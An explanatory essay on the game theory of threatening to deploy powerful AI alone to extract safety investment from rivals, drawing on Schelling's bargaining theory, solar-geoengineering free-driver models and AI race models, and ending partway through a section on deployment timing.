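# Threats to deploy AI alone as leverage for safety investment

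## What is a threat to deploy alone, and what could it win?

A threat to deploy alone is a move in bargaining over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). A developer or a state, the *threatener*, announces that it will put a powerful AI system to use without the agreement of others who would bear part of the risk, unless those others do more to make AI safe. Using the system without their agreement is *unilateral deployment*, and the party being threatened is the *target*. The threatener wants *safety investment*, which means money, computing power or time spent on lowering the risk from AI, or speed that the target gives up for the same purpose.

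The announcement works as a threat only because deployment can hurt people who had no say in it. Suppose a company has trained a system that would be very profitable but that it cannot yet fully control. If the system goes wrong, it harms the company, its rivals, and people in other countries. The damage to everyone but the company is the *external harm*, and a target that expected none would have no reason to offer the company anything in return for waiting.

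### Why safety investment falls short

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a founding study of bargaining, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes a drainage ditch that would protect two houses, cost $1,000 and be worth $800 to each owner. Neither owner will dig it alone, although together they would gain $600. Schelling expects this ditch to get dug because two neighbours can split the bill, but if there were two hundred, each could hope that the rest would pay. Someone who benefits while leaving the cost to others is a *free rider*.

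Much of AI safety resembles the ditch. Once published, a method for catching dangerous behaviour in a model protects people who paid nothing towards it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that companies bear the costs of their safety measures but cannot capture all the benefits, so they spend too little, and that states face the same temptation. They allow for an exception that the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", an actor that gains enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do, like an owner to whom the ditch is worth $1,100. A great power might be in that position on AI safety. Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers acting separately could still push one another into a faster race.

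The shortfall in safety spending is uneven. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which competing firms build products on one provider's language model. Competition generally drives the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider may spend too little because it does not collect the full value of its spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes harm to people outside the market, such as those whose faces appear in fake intimate images, and notes that a firm that invests heavily in reducing risk may fall behind one that hurries.

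*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies these pressures in a model of three labs, each choosing how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stakes of all three, so each counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning it. If they race, they pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A single rule binding all three would lengthen that period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

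Gan then removes the pressures one at a time. If speed no longer helped a lab win the prize, but each lab still counted only its third of the hazard, the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. If each lab counted all the hazard it created but still chased the prize, the chance would be 33%. Averaged over both orders of removing the pressures, the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule, or 44% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. The scenario is illustrative, not a forecast, but it suggests that a threatener has more to overcome than free riding, because the target may also be holding back on safety for fear of losing the race, quite possibly to the threatener.

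### What the power to go ahead changes

Suppose one of the two neighbours has a pump that would dry his own garden by draining it into the other's. He would rather have the ditch than run the pump, but he would rather run the pump than leave his garden wet. The pump doesn't change the price of the ditch, but it makes free riding less attractive, because a neighbour who refuses to help pay now faces a flooded garden instead of a damp one.

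A developer that can deploy AI alone is a *free driver*. Economists who study solar geoengineering (schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight) use this term for a party that can cheaply impose its preferred level of a shared condition on everyone.

Rivals can sometimes restrain each other without any such imbalance. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that share the risk of a disaster, which arises when the leading firm's capabilities exceed a steadily rising safety threshold. When the risk is low enough, both firms race. When it is high enough, both pace themselves out of self-interest alone, and in between, either pattern can sustain itself. The prospect of racing each other later can also give both firms a reason to hold back now. That prospect applies equally to both, and it can only slow development, because safety in the model advances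 at a fixed rate that neither firm can raise. Someone who threatens to deploy alone, by contrast, wants the other side to contribute to safety.

### A two-move example

B, the target, first chooses whether to invest in safety. A, the threatener, sees the choice and then either deploys its system or holds it back. The table lists the payoffs for each outcome, A's first.

| | A holds | A deploys |
|---|---|---|
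| B invests | 6, 5 | 4, 0 |
| B does not invest | 2, 7 | 3, 1 |

You can solve such a game by *backward induction*, which means working out what the last player would do in each situation and then what the earlier player would choose, knowing this. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev 2014), a set of lecture notes, uses this method to find which threats and promises are *credible*. A threat is credible if the other side has reason to believe it, because carrying it out would serve the speaker when the time comes or would be hard to avoid.

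If B has invested, A gets 6 by holding and 4 by deploying, so A holds. B's money might, for example, make a safer system worth waiting for. If B has not invested, A gets 2 by holding and 3 by deploying, so A deploys. B can foresee both responses, so it invests, which gets it 5 rather than 1.

If A could not deploy alone, B would choose between payoffs of 5 and 7, so it would keep its money and leave A with 2. The power to deploy alone is therefore worth 4 to A and lowers B's payoff by 2, even though A never has to use it.

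If A's payoff from holding after no investment rises from 2 to 4 and the rest of the table stays the same, A prefers to hold whether or not B invests. B knows that A would not carry out the threat, so it declines to invest, and the game ends with 4 for A and 7 for B. A now gets 4 instead of 6 because refusal has become more tolerable for it. Deployment would harm B as much as before, but the severity of that harm does not make the threat credible.

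B will seldom know A's payoffs that well. Suppose B thinks A would deploy with probability *p*. Investing brings B 5 either way, while refusing brings 7 − 6*p* on average, which is less than 5 once *p* exceeds one third. So B should invest even if it thinks the threat is probably a bluff, as long as *p* is above that threshold. The external harm does matter here. If deployment left B with 4 instead of 1, B should invest only if *p* exceeded two thirds.

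### Threats, warnings and promises

Schelling defines a *threat* as a declaration that one will do something, if defied, that one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. If the speaker would want to do it anyway, Schelling suggests calling the statement a *warning*. A householder warns a trespasser by saying he will call the police, and threatens him by saying he will shoot. In the original game A only warns B, because deploying is A's best reply to refusal. A would have to threaten only after the 2 becomes a 4, and would then need a *commitment device*, an arrangement made in advance that removes or penalises the option of backing down. A penalty of more than 1 for holding after a refusal would be enough.

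People often use "threat" for both threats and warnings, so a threatener in the broad sense may be issuing either. The difference affects what the target should ask. Schelling points out that a warning can help both sides: if B had wrongly believed that A would wait, their payoffs would have been 3 and 1 instead of 6 and 5. But a warning is hard to prove, because a developer that would hold its system back has good reason to talk like one that would deploy it. B therefore needs evidence about A's incentives more than a firmer statement of A's intentions.

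A *promise* commits the speaker to something the other side wants, and some threats fail without one. Schelling gives a game in which one player, by pairing a threat with a promise, gets 5 instead of 2 and leaves the opponent with 4 instead of 5. The threat alone gains him nothing, because the opponent would suffer even after complying. A's threat against B fails for the same reason if deploying after B invests is worth 7 to A. A would then deploy whether or not B invested. B would get 0 by investing and 1 by refusing, so B would refuse.

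A threat needs *assurance*, the promise that the harm will not follow if the target complies. Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the victim must see the pain as contingent on his own behaviour. In the original table, A's payoffs supply the assurance, since A does better by holding once B has paid. But a real developer may find its system more valuable after the safety work, and so be more tempted to release it early. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), by researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the related problem of how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If the United States were certain to gain the new capabilities alone, a believable commitment would be difficult, though perhaps achievable with great policy effort and technical breakthroughs. Realistic uncertainty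 about American capabilities and intentions makes the task easier.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) observes that skill at commitment helps in making threats as well as promises, and that coercion, unlike cooperation, is not guaranteed to make anyone better off on balance. A's gain of 4 exceeds B's loss of 2 only because of the payoffs chosen for the table. If holding after investment were worth 2.5 to A and deploying after investment 2.2, B would still invest, but A would gain only 0.5 while B would lose 2.

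### Asking the target to act

*Deterrence* aims to keep someone from starting something. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling coined the word *compellence* for the effort to make someone do something. A demand for more safety investment is compellence, which is harder than deterrence.

One reason is that a demand for action needs a deadline, whereas someone who deters can draw a line and wait indefinitely. Schelling notes that compliance becomes impossible if the deadline is too early and unnecessary if it is too late. Safety research can take years, while the threatener's lead over its rivals may last only months.

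A demand to cooperate is also harder to state than a demand to stop, because "cooperate" leaves open how much and for how long. In Gan's model, when every lab is forced to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs respond by raising their capability share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, still far above the 4% that coordination would achieve with the same safety share. A threatener that asked only for safety spending could get it while its rivals developed capabilities faster.

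A target who gives in to one demand has to wonder whether another will follow, and Schelling finds it much harder to give reassurance about this in compellence than in deterrence. The threatener must also be able to stop the pressure. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where some money is hidden, until the mate points out that a dead man cannot tell him. Deployment can be similarly irreversible. A company that has published its model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, so it has nothing left to offer in return for the target's money.

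### Stopping others, or simply going ahead

A threat to deploy is easy to confuse with a threat to stop someone else from deploying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states respond to any rival's bid for dominance through AI with preventive sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar world, in which fear of interference leads states to keep their own AI development at a low level, but it expresses considerable uncertainty about how stable that world would be. In both cases, the state making the threat can sabotage a rival's project and asks the rival to refrain, whereas a party that threatens to deploy alone has its own project and asks the target to contribute. The target of such a threat could respond with sabotage.

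A company may also deploy without bargaining, because it expects to profit or because it thinks a rival's system would be worse. If it announces the date beforehand but nothing the others do would change its mind, the announcement only informs them. An outsider could easily mistake it for a threat, particularly if the company also complained about how little others spend on safety. The two can be told apart by whether the company has named something that would make it wait.

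### Who might threaten whom

Among companies, a lab with a system ready before its rivals is the most obvious one to make the threat. It could demand that they devote a fixed share of their computing power to safety, or slow down. Its rivals have reason to agree because they share the hazard, but they may resist because every month they give up may help the lab threatening them. Competition law could also hinder an agreement.

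A company might instead press a government to fund safety research and testing, or to hold the company's competitors to a standard the company already meets. A government can outlaw the deployment, which no rival company can do, so the threat's force depends on whether officials would use that power against a firm they may rely on. A government with its own AI system could also put pressure on the company.

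The stakes are largest between states, which answer to no common authority. Blomquist and colleagues stress the gap between the few countries that develop frontier AI and the many that mostly use what others build. A leading state's deployment could endanger all of them, but most have little safety investment to offer. The other leading developers have the most to contribute, but they are also the states best able to retaliate against a threat.

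## When would such a threat make others contribute more?

The closest formal models of such a threat come from climate economics. The shared good is *abatement*, meaning cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, which countries leave to one another. The step that one country could take alone is solar geoengineering. *The Tuvalu Syndrome* (Millard-Ball, 2012) argues that a cheap way to cool the planet could just as plausibly strengthen the will to cut emissions as weaken it, which is what many people fear. A country facing ruin from warming, such as the low-lying island state of Tuvalu, might go ahead with geoengineering by itself. To prevent this, countries that feared the side effects might cut emissions far enough that Tuvalu no longer wanted to.

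Climate treaties lack a good punishment for countries that stay out. Millard-Ball wants one that is severe enough to deter them, that the enforcers would carry out, and that works without the offender's consent. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus a penalty in the next period, but it could then postpone this again to the following period. Trade sanctions can be so expensive for the countries imposing them that the threat isn't credible. Geoengineering could do better on all three criteria, provided that it has harmful side effects and most of them fall outside the country that deploys it.

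Millard-Ball gives several reasons to expect such uneven effects. Making leaves more reflective might moisten soils in the United States but leave parts of Australia and the subtropics with less water. Particles in the stratosphere could thin the ozone layer, which would mostly harm countries in the far south. Cooling doesn't reduce ocean acidity, so a landlocked country would benefit more than one that depends on fishing. An unstable government might care little about the cost of keeping the scheme running decades later.

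### Four stages and an indifference point

The model has *N* identical countries. Each first decides whether to join an abatement treaty. The members then choose how much to abate to maximise their combined payoff. The other countries see this, and each chooses the abatement that maximises its own payoff. Finally, every country decides whether to deploy a geoengineering scheme, and if several decide to, one of them succeeds at random.

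Each country's payoff is

*B*(*Q*) − *C*(*q*) + *G* − *D*

where *Q* is the abatement of all countries together and *q* is the country's own. *B* is what the country gains from total abatement and *C* is what its own share costs. *G* is its net gain from deploying its own scheme, and *D* is the harm it suffers if someone else deploys. Both are zero if nobody does. *G* shrinks as total abatement grows, because a country with less warming to fear has less use for a sunshade.

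Backward induction starts from the last stage, where a country deploys if *G* is positive. *G* falls to zero at some level of total abatement, called the *indifference point*. The country deploys if abatement is below this point and otherwise holds back (Millard-Ball assumes that it holds back at the point itself).

Millard-Ball's first proposition is that the prospect of deployment can raise total abatement to the indifference point if countries would want to deploy at the level of abatement they would otherwise have chosen. No country cuts back from there as long as the harm from deployment plus the lost benefits of abatement outweighs the savings. The second proposition is that the same prospect can sustain a treaty that every country joins. This is more surprising, because models of this kind usually predict that only a few will join. A country tempted to stay out would expect the members,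 who move first, to abate less and leave it to make up the difference.

### Ten countries

Millard-Ball illustrates the propositions with simple formulas. The benefit of abatement is *bQ*, and its cost is *cq*²/2. The gain from deploying is *g* − *Q*, so the indifference point is *Q* = *g*. The external harm is a fixed amount *d*. This example uses ten countries, with *b* = *c* = 1 and *g* = 20.

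Without geoengineering, each country gains 1 from every unit of abatement, whichever country does it. After a country has abated *q* units, its next unit costs *q*, so a country acting for itself stops at 1, and ten such countries abate 10 units. If three of them form a treaty, they count the benefit to all three and abate 3 units each. The other seven still abate 1 each, so the total is 16. After abatement costs, each member gets 16 − 4.5 = 11.5 and each outsider gets 15.5. A member that left would also get 11.5, because the remaining two would cut back to 2 units each, so it has no reason to leave. A fourth member would get 14 instead of 15.5, so nobody else joins. If all ten counted the benefits to everyone, each would abate 10 units, the total would be 100, and each would get 50.

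Now suppose that geoengineering becomes available. At 16 units of abatement, deploying is worth 20 − 16 = 4, so every country would want to deploy. To prevent this, the ten agree to abate 2 units each. Total abatement is then 20 units, so no country gains by deploying, and each gets 20 − 2 = 18.

One country considers cheating while the other nine keep to abating 2 each. If it lets deployment happen, its best choice is to abate 0.9. It stops slightly short of 1 because further abatement would reduce the value of the scheme it has a one-in-ten chance of deploying. Total abatement falls to 18.9, and all ten countries try to deploy.

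| | Abates 2 | Abates 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of total abatement | 20 | 18.9 |
| Cost of its own abatement | −2 | −0.405 |
| One-in-ten chance of gaining 1.1 by deploying | 0 | +0.11 |
| Nine-in-ten chance of suffering *d* | 0 | −0.9*d* |
| Payoff | 18 | 18.605 − 0.9*d* |

A country gains nothing by cheating if 18 is at least 18.605 − 0.9*d*, which means that the harm *d* must be at least about 0.67. That is less than 4% of what each country gets from keeping the agreement. A small harm is enough because a country saves little by cheating.

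Millard-Ball finds three regions among the combinations of *g* and *d*. Where *g* is low (16 or less here), nobody wants to deploy and abatement stays at 16. Where *g* is higher but *d* is small, countries would rather accept deployment than pay to prevent it. They also abate less than before. If a three-member treaty still formed, its members would abate 2.7 each and the outsiders 0.9, for a total of 14.4. The threat raises abatement only where both *g* and *d* are large enough. The worry that geoengineering would undermine emission cuts describes the second region, where side effects are small, and Millard-Ball thinks too little is known about those effects to say which region the world is in.

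### How much the threat can win

The deployer in this model needs no commitment device. At 18.9 units, deploying is worth 1.1 to whoever does it, so the deployer would go ahead even without having promised to. Schelling calls this a warning rather than a threat. The deployer's assurance to the others needs no commitment device either, because once they have brought the total to 20, it has nothing to gain by breaking its word.

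But this also limits what the deployer can gain. It cannot credibly ask for a twenty-first unit, since everyone knows it would hold back at 20. The threat adds 4 units to the original 16, while the best outcome for the group would require adding 84. It raises the ten countries' combined payoff from 143 to 180, out of a possible 500.

Greater external harm would not lift that ceiling. If *d* were 10 instead of 1, cheating would be less attractive, but the total would still stop at 20, because the deployer's gain doesn't depend on what others suffer. To win more, it would have to want deployment more, and that in turn makes greater demands on the harm. A country whose share is *q* gains (*q* − 0.9)²/2 by cheating, before counting the expected harm of 0.9*d*. With equal shares, the threat therefore needs at least the following harm:

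| Indifference point | Each country's share | Least harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 3 | 2.45 |
| 50 | 5 | 9.34 |
| 100 | 10 | 46 |

Raising the indifference point from 20 to 100 multiplies the demand by five and the necessary harm by almost seventy, so a desperate deployer can ask for a lot, but only from countries it could hurt very badly.

The second proposition has a problem in the ten-country case. Millard-Ball assumes that the treaty's target is the indifference point, but ten members who maximised their combined payoff would choose a total of 100 units, and that treaty would collapse. If one country left, the other nine would abate 9 units each, and the leaver could abate 1 and get a payoff of 81.5 instead of 50. Nobody would want to deploy with 82 units of total abatement, so the threat wouldn't deter the country from leaving. The threat can hold a ten-member treaty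 together only if the members limit themselves to a total of 20 units and the remaining nine don't become more ambitious when one leaves.

If the nine keep to that target, they can make a country worse off for leaving. Suppose *d* is 5. By the same rule, a lone outsider would abate up to 3.9 units rather than let deployment happen. The nine, moving first, could therefore abate about 1.8 each and leave the outsider to supply the rest. The outsider would get about 12.4 instead of 18, and would have done better to join. The size of each country's share is open to bargaining for the same reason. Millard-Ball notes that many divisions of the burden would prevent deployment, and that some are much harsher on particular countries than others.

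### Where the argument is weakest

Targets may believe a threat and still not respond to it. Suppose there is no treaty and each country expects the others to abate only 0.9 units. The total will be 9 and someone will deploy. One country could prevent this only by abating 11.9 units, which would be worthwhile only if the harm, *d*, were above 67. So for any *d* between 0.67 and 67, the ten countries could settle at 20 units without deployment or at 9 units with it. Each would get 18 without deployment and about 9 at most with it, but no country can move the group to the better outcome alone. Millard-Ball acknowledges that both outcomes may be equilibria but does not discuss which institutions would lead countries to the better one. This is a serious gap for a threatener facing several targets, because each may believe the threat and still not contribute, expecting the others to fall short.

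Treating the countries as identical is another simplification. Each is both threatener and target, and fears the nine-in-ten chance that a rival's scheme will be the one deployed. If only one country could deploy, it would not accept the same terms as the others. With the other nine abating 18 units in total, it could abate nothing, deploy, and get 20 instead of 18. The nine would have to supply 19.5 units before it would agree to abate 1 and not deploy. Millard-Ball allows for this in his story about Tuvalu, where every country joins the treaty except possibly Tuvalu.

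He also sketches what might happen if countries had different indifference points. Those that would never deploy first abate enough to satisfy whichever of the remaining countries is least eager to deploy. That country joins them, and the enlarged group abates enough to satisfy the next, until even the most eager country is willing to hold off. The process works only if each step is worth its cost to the group. One country with a very high indifference point could stop it, and that country would then deploy despite the others' abatement.

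In another storyline, the "rush to geoengineer", the first country to deploy gains a lasting advantage. Whoever first placed a cloud of small spacecraft between the Earth and the Sun could set the amount of cooling for everyone. The European Union might launch before anyone had tested the system properly, for fear that China or the United States would go first, and might choose a design that others would find hard to override. Millard-Ball concludes that this extra danger would make abatement more attractive. That seems too hopeful, because a government that deploys to avoid coming second has a reason to do so even at 20 units, so the rush raises the indifference point as well as the harm. The formal model can't settle the matter because it leaves out interaction between competing schemes.

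It also leaves out a military response. Millard-Ball recognises that someone might destroy Tuvalu's equipment, but he thinks public sympathy might restrain democracies and that nobody could easily use force against a deployer like China or the United States.

The most important assumption may be that deployment is all or nothing. Millard-Ball defends it by arguing that, although a country can choose how many particles to release, it either starts a scheme or it doesn't, and stopping is difficult. In the model, the countries therefore suffer the full harm even if total abatement falls short of 20 by only a hundredth of a unit, so each of the ten can regard its own contribution as decisive.

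### When deployment comes in degrees

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) assumes that each country has a preferred amount of geoengineering, benefits from increases up to that amount, and loses from any excess. He calls such a thing a "gob", because it can be a good or a bad. He also assumes that any country can add to the total at no cost and that nobody can readily undo what another has added. The free driver is therefore the country that wants the most geoengineering.

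Weitzman tentatively proposes counting a unit of excess cooling as three times as bad as a unit of shortfall, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If five equally populous countries want 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units of cooling and all get 10, their losses add up to 22.5. Their losses would total only 5 with no geoengineering, and 3.5 at the best level, which is 2 units. His remedy is a vote in which any increase needs the support of three quarters of the world's population and any decrease needs only a quarter. In this example, the vote would settle on 2 units.

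Weitzman's countries have fixed preferences, so the other four can do nothing to make the free driver want less. McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues (2024), in *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering*, give them a way to do it. In their model a country's preferred amount of geoengineering is

γ(*Q*° − *Q*)

where *Q*° is the level of abatement that would be best for all countries together if geoengineering did not exist. The expression in brackets is the shortfall in abatement. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much geoengineering the country wants for each unit of that shortfall. The country with the highest γ is the free driver. When the others abate more, the shortfall narrows and the free driver deploys less.

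This gives the others a reason to abate that they would not have in a world without geoengineering, which McEvoy and colleagues call the *anti-driver incentive*. Let θ be the benefit of each unit of geoengineering up to a country's preferred amount, and φ the loss from each unit beyond it. With *n* countries sharing a benefit of *b* per unit of abatement, a country acting alone abates

*b*/(*cn*) − θγ/*c* + φ(γmax − γ)/*c*

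Without geoengineering, each country would abate *b*/(*cn*). With it, a country subtracts θγ/*c* because geoengineering partly substitutes for abatement, and adds φ(γmax − γ)/*c* to protect itself from excess geoengineering by the free driver, the country with the highest γ, γmax. The added amount is zero for the free driver, so it always abates less than it would without geoengineering. Total abatement rises only if the average γ is less than φ/(θ + φ) of γmax. This requires most countries to want much less geoengineering than the free driver, or excess geoengineering to hurt them a great deal.

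Suppose five countries have γ values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, with *b* = *c* = 1. If excess hurts as much as a wanted unit helps, with θ and φ both 0.1, total abatement falls from 1 to 0.9. If excess hurts three times as much, as in Weitzman's proposal, the total rises to 1.2. The same free driver can therefore raise or lower abatement among the same countries, depending on the ratio of harm from excess to benefit from a wanted unit, which nobody has measured well.

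McEvoy and colleagues prove that anti-driver incentives could close the whole gap without a treaty, but only under extreme conditions. With four countries at γ = 0.1, a free driver at γ = 0.6, and θ = 0.1, φ would have to be 2.05, which means a unit of excess would do more than twenty times as much harm as a wanted unit does good.

### Why identical countries stop at three

If all countries have the same γ, the free driver's choice suits everybody. Nobody needs protection, and geoengineering merely makes abatement less valuable. Treaties then attract no more members than before. The working-paper version of the study, by McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues (2023), shows that a member of a treaty with *s* countries gains by staying, compared with leaving, an amount equal to

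(*b* − *n*θγ)² (*s* − 1)(3 − *s*) / (2*cn*²)

This becomes negative when *s* exceeds 3. A higher γ reduces the amount but can't change its sign, because the benefits and costs of staying shrink in proportion. With five countries and γ = 0.5, a stable treaty still has three members, but total abatement drops from 2.2 to 1.65.

Millard-Ball's countries are identical too, yet all of them may join. The models differ in who benefits from deployment. In McEvoy and colleagues' model, identical countries want the same amount of geoengineering and share its benefits. In Millard-Ball's, the country that deploys keeps the benefits and the rest suffer, so even identical countries fear one another's deployment. It also matters whether deployment is all-or-nothing. When it comes in degrees, a country that abates slightly less provokes slightly more geoengineering, and the extra harm may be smaller than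 what the country saves. How well either model applies to AI therefore partly depends on whether releasing a system is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree.

### What the simulations find

When countries differ, treaty size has no general mathematical solution, so McEvoy and colleagues use numerical examples with five countries. Without geoengineering, three of them form a treaty, total abatement is 2.2 units and the combined payoff is 1.62. The optimum would be 5 units of abatement and a combined payoff of 2.5.

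In the first case, the γ values range from 0.2 to 0.8, and θ and φ are both 0.1. Only pairs of countries can then form a stable treaty. Total abatement is between 1.18 and 1.34, depending on the pair, well below the 2.2 that the countries managed when nobody could deploy. The most effective pair is the two countries that want the least geoengineering. The free driver would get 0.54 in a treaty with all five countries and 0.78 by staying out while the other four cooperated, so it has no reason to join.

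They then make the free driver far more dangerous, setting φ to 0.55 and γ to 0.1 for four countries and 0.6 for the free driver. Even without a treaty, total abatement rises from 1 to 2, because the four abate 0.465 each to protect themselves. Each of the four still loses about 0.5, while the free driver gains 0.57. If three of the four form a treaty, they abate 1.4 each and bring the total to 4.79, close to the optimum of 5. The free driver then cuts its geoengineering from 1.8 units to about 0.13.

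This threat more than doubles total abatement, but it leaves the three members worse off. They get −0.07 each, compared with 0.26 in the treaty they could have had if geoengineering did not exist. The free driver abates only 0.14 and gets 0.96. The combined payoff is 1.54, slightly lower than the 1.62 available without geoengineering. The treaty helps its members only in comparison with facing the free driver without a treaty.

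In other examples in the working paper, stable treaties have well over three members when there are more countries and the free driver does enough harm. McEvoy and colleagues do not regard this as the likely outcome, because they lack evidence to justify assuming that an excess unit does more than five times as much harm as a wanted unit does good. The version published in 2024 is more cautious, concluding that even large stable treaties bring only modest efficiency gains over no cooperation. Neither version includes uncertainty about side effects. The working paper also notes that a country might hesitate to deploy for fear of becoming a pariah, which would weaken the threat.

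### Similar countries free-ride, different ones may overpay

Moreno-Cruz (2015), in *Mitigation and the Geoengineering Threat*, had already found that the outcome depends on how similar the countries are. His model has two countries, which choose abatement first and geoengineering second. If the two suffer similar damage, the prospect of geoengineering gives each a greater incentive to free-ride on the other's abatement, which agrees with McEvoy's result for identical countries. If they differ enough, a country may abate more to influence the other's later choice of geoengineering.

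Moreno-Cruz adds that countries with different interests may abate too much. The ten-country example produces the same result if the indifference point is 120 instead of 20 and the external harm is 70. Each country will then abate 12 units if the others do, because that is better than suffering deployment. It gets 120 − 72 = 48, less than the 50 it would get at 100 units if nobody could deploy. The countries supply the last 20 units only to prevent deployment, since those units cost them more than they are worth as abatement.

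## Does the same logic hold for AI?

In the climate models, a country gains less from deploying alone as the others cut emissions, and once they have cut enough, it no longer wants to deploy. That is why the threat can win cuts from them. A threat to deploy AI needs the same property. The threatener must do better by deploying than by holding back while the target does little about safety. That gain must shrink as the target invests more, and reach zero at a level of investment the target can afford. Otherwise the threatener will want to deploy however much the target invests, and the threat gives the target no reason to invest.

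Geoengineering easily meets this condition because it is a substitute for emission cuts, but AI is not a substitute for AI safety in the same way. Developers deploy AI for profit or power, or to keep someone else from deploying it first. Safety work may leave those reasons unchanged, and it may even make a system easier to release.

### Three cases

Tan offers a formula that separates the motives. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and takes the whole prize *V* if its system is safe. If the system is unsafe, both states lose *D*. A state that lets its rival go first gets no prize, but it still suffers if the rival's system fails. Let *p* be the chance that a state's own system is safe and *r*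 the chance that its rival's is. The state's gain from going first is then

*pV* − *I* + *D*(*p* − *r*)

The first two terms are the expected profit. The last term, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is the harm a state expects to prevent by deploying its own system before a more dangerous one arrives.

Tan uses the formula to explain why states race and does not discuss demands for safety investment. The other race models do not include such demands either. Applying the formula to a threat is therefore an inference, as are the conclusions drawn here from the other models.

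Suppose *I* is 10, *D* is 100, and the threatener thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance. The table shows the threatener's gain from deploying for a small prize and a large one. In the middle column, the rival raises its system's chance of being safe to 90%. In the last column, both sides learn something that makes each system 15 percentage points safer.

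| | Rival does nothing | Rival makes its own system safer | Both systems become safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize of 20 | 36 | −4 | 39 |
| Prize of 200 | 180 | 140 | 210 |

When the prize is small, the threatener wants to deploy mainly because it fears a careless rival. The rival's safety work removes that fear and pushes the threatener's gain from deploying below zero, so the threat can work. When the prize is large, the same work only reduces the gain from 180 to 140, so it doesn't stop the threatener from deploying.

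With either prize, a threatener that demanded shared safety knowledge would have a stronger incentive to deploy after getting it, because the knowledge raises its chance of collecting the prize and leaves the difference between the two systems unchanged. The gain from deploying would fall only if the rival's system improved at least 1.2 times as much as the threatener's own with the small prize, or at least three times as much with the large one.

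The formula also shows which threateners a rival can satisfy. If the rival's system were perfectly safe, the gain from deploying would be *pV* − *I* − *D*(1 − *p*), which is the threatener's expected payoff from its own deployment, including the risk of disaster. This is −14 with the small prize and 130 with the large one. So a rival's safety work can stop only a threatener that expects its own deployment to turn out badly but would deploy anyway because it expects the rival's to be worse. Even then, with the small prize, the rival's system must be 86% safe, which is safer than the threatener's own, and the threatener must let the rival deploy first.

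Much depends on what the threatener believes about its rival, and Tan suggests that developers tend to think well of themselves. He notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI have each justified taking part in the race by pointing to the dangers of leaving it to others. If all three are sincere, each could threaten the others on the same grounds, and none would easily accept that a rival had become the safer developer.

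### Enmity and the race to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman began this line of modelling in 2016 with a "race to the precipice". Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate their model. Each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is also the chance that no disaster follows. The payoffs are

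winner: *s*

every loser: (1 − *e*)*s*

where *s* is the winner's safety in both lines and *e* is *enmity*, which measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. At zero, a developer doesn't mind who wins. At 1, it would as soon have the disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability and that enmity is 0.8. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.2. Winning is then worth about *s* − 0.2 to the runner-up, while losing is worth 0.2*s*. The runner-up does better by overtaking if *s* is above 0.25, so the leader chooses 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Halving enmity to 0.4 would double safety to 0.5.

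Here the leader is the one that gains from acting alone, getting 0.25 while the runner-up gets 0.05. But the leader would gain more from a careful deployment than from a rushed one, and only the runner-up's willingness to cut safety prevents that. If the runner-up bound itself to a safety level of at least 0.5, it could overtake only a leader whose safety was above 0.7. The leader could then raise its safety to 0.7, which would give it 0.7 and the runner-up 0.14.

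The leader could therefore get the runner-up to take more care by threatening to release a rushed system otherwise. The leader would still deploy, but it would no longer have a reason to hurry. The runner-up also gains from this bargain, so it would want to commit to taking more care even without a threat, if it had a way to do so.

More competitors make the race more dangerous. If the greatest possible capability is 0.5 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 83% with two developers and 92% with five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which makes disaster more likely once AGI arrives. The paper also finds that a firm can sometimes benefit from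 a believable commitment to go slower, because its competitors then slow down too.

### When to deploy, and which version

In the race to the precipice, everyone chooses once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states repeatedly decide whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys must also choose a version. The most capable version it can build is the most likely to win the race but also the most likely to cause a disaster. A less capable version is safer because the state understands it better.

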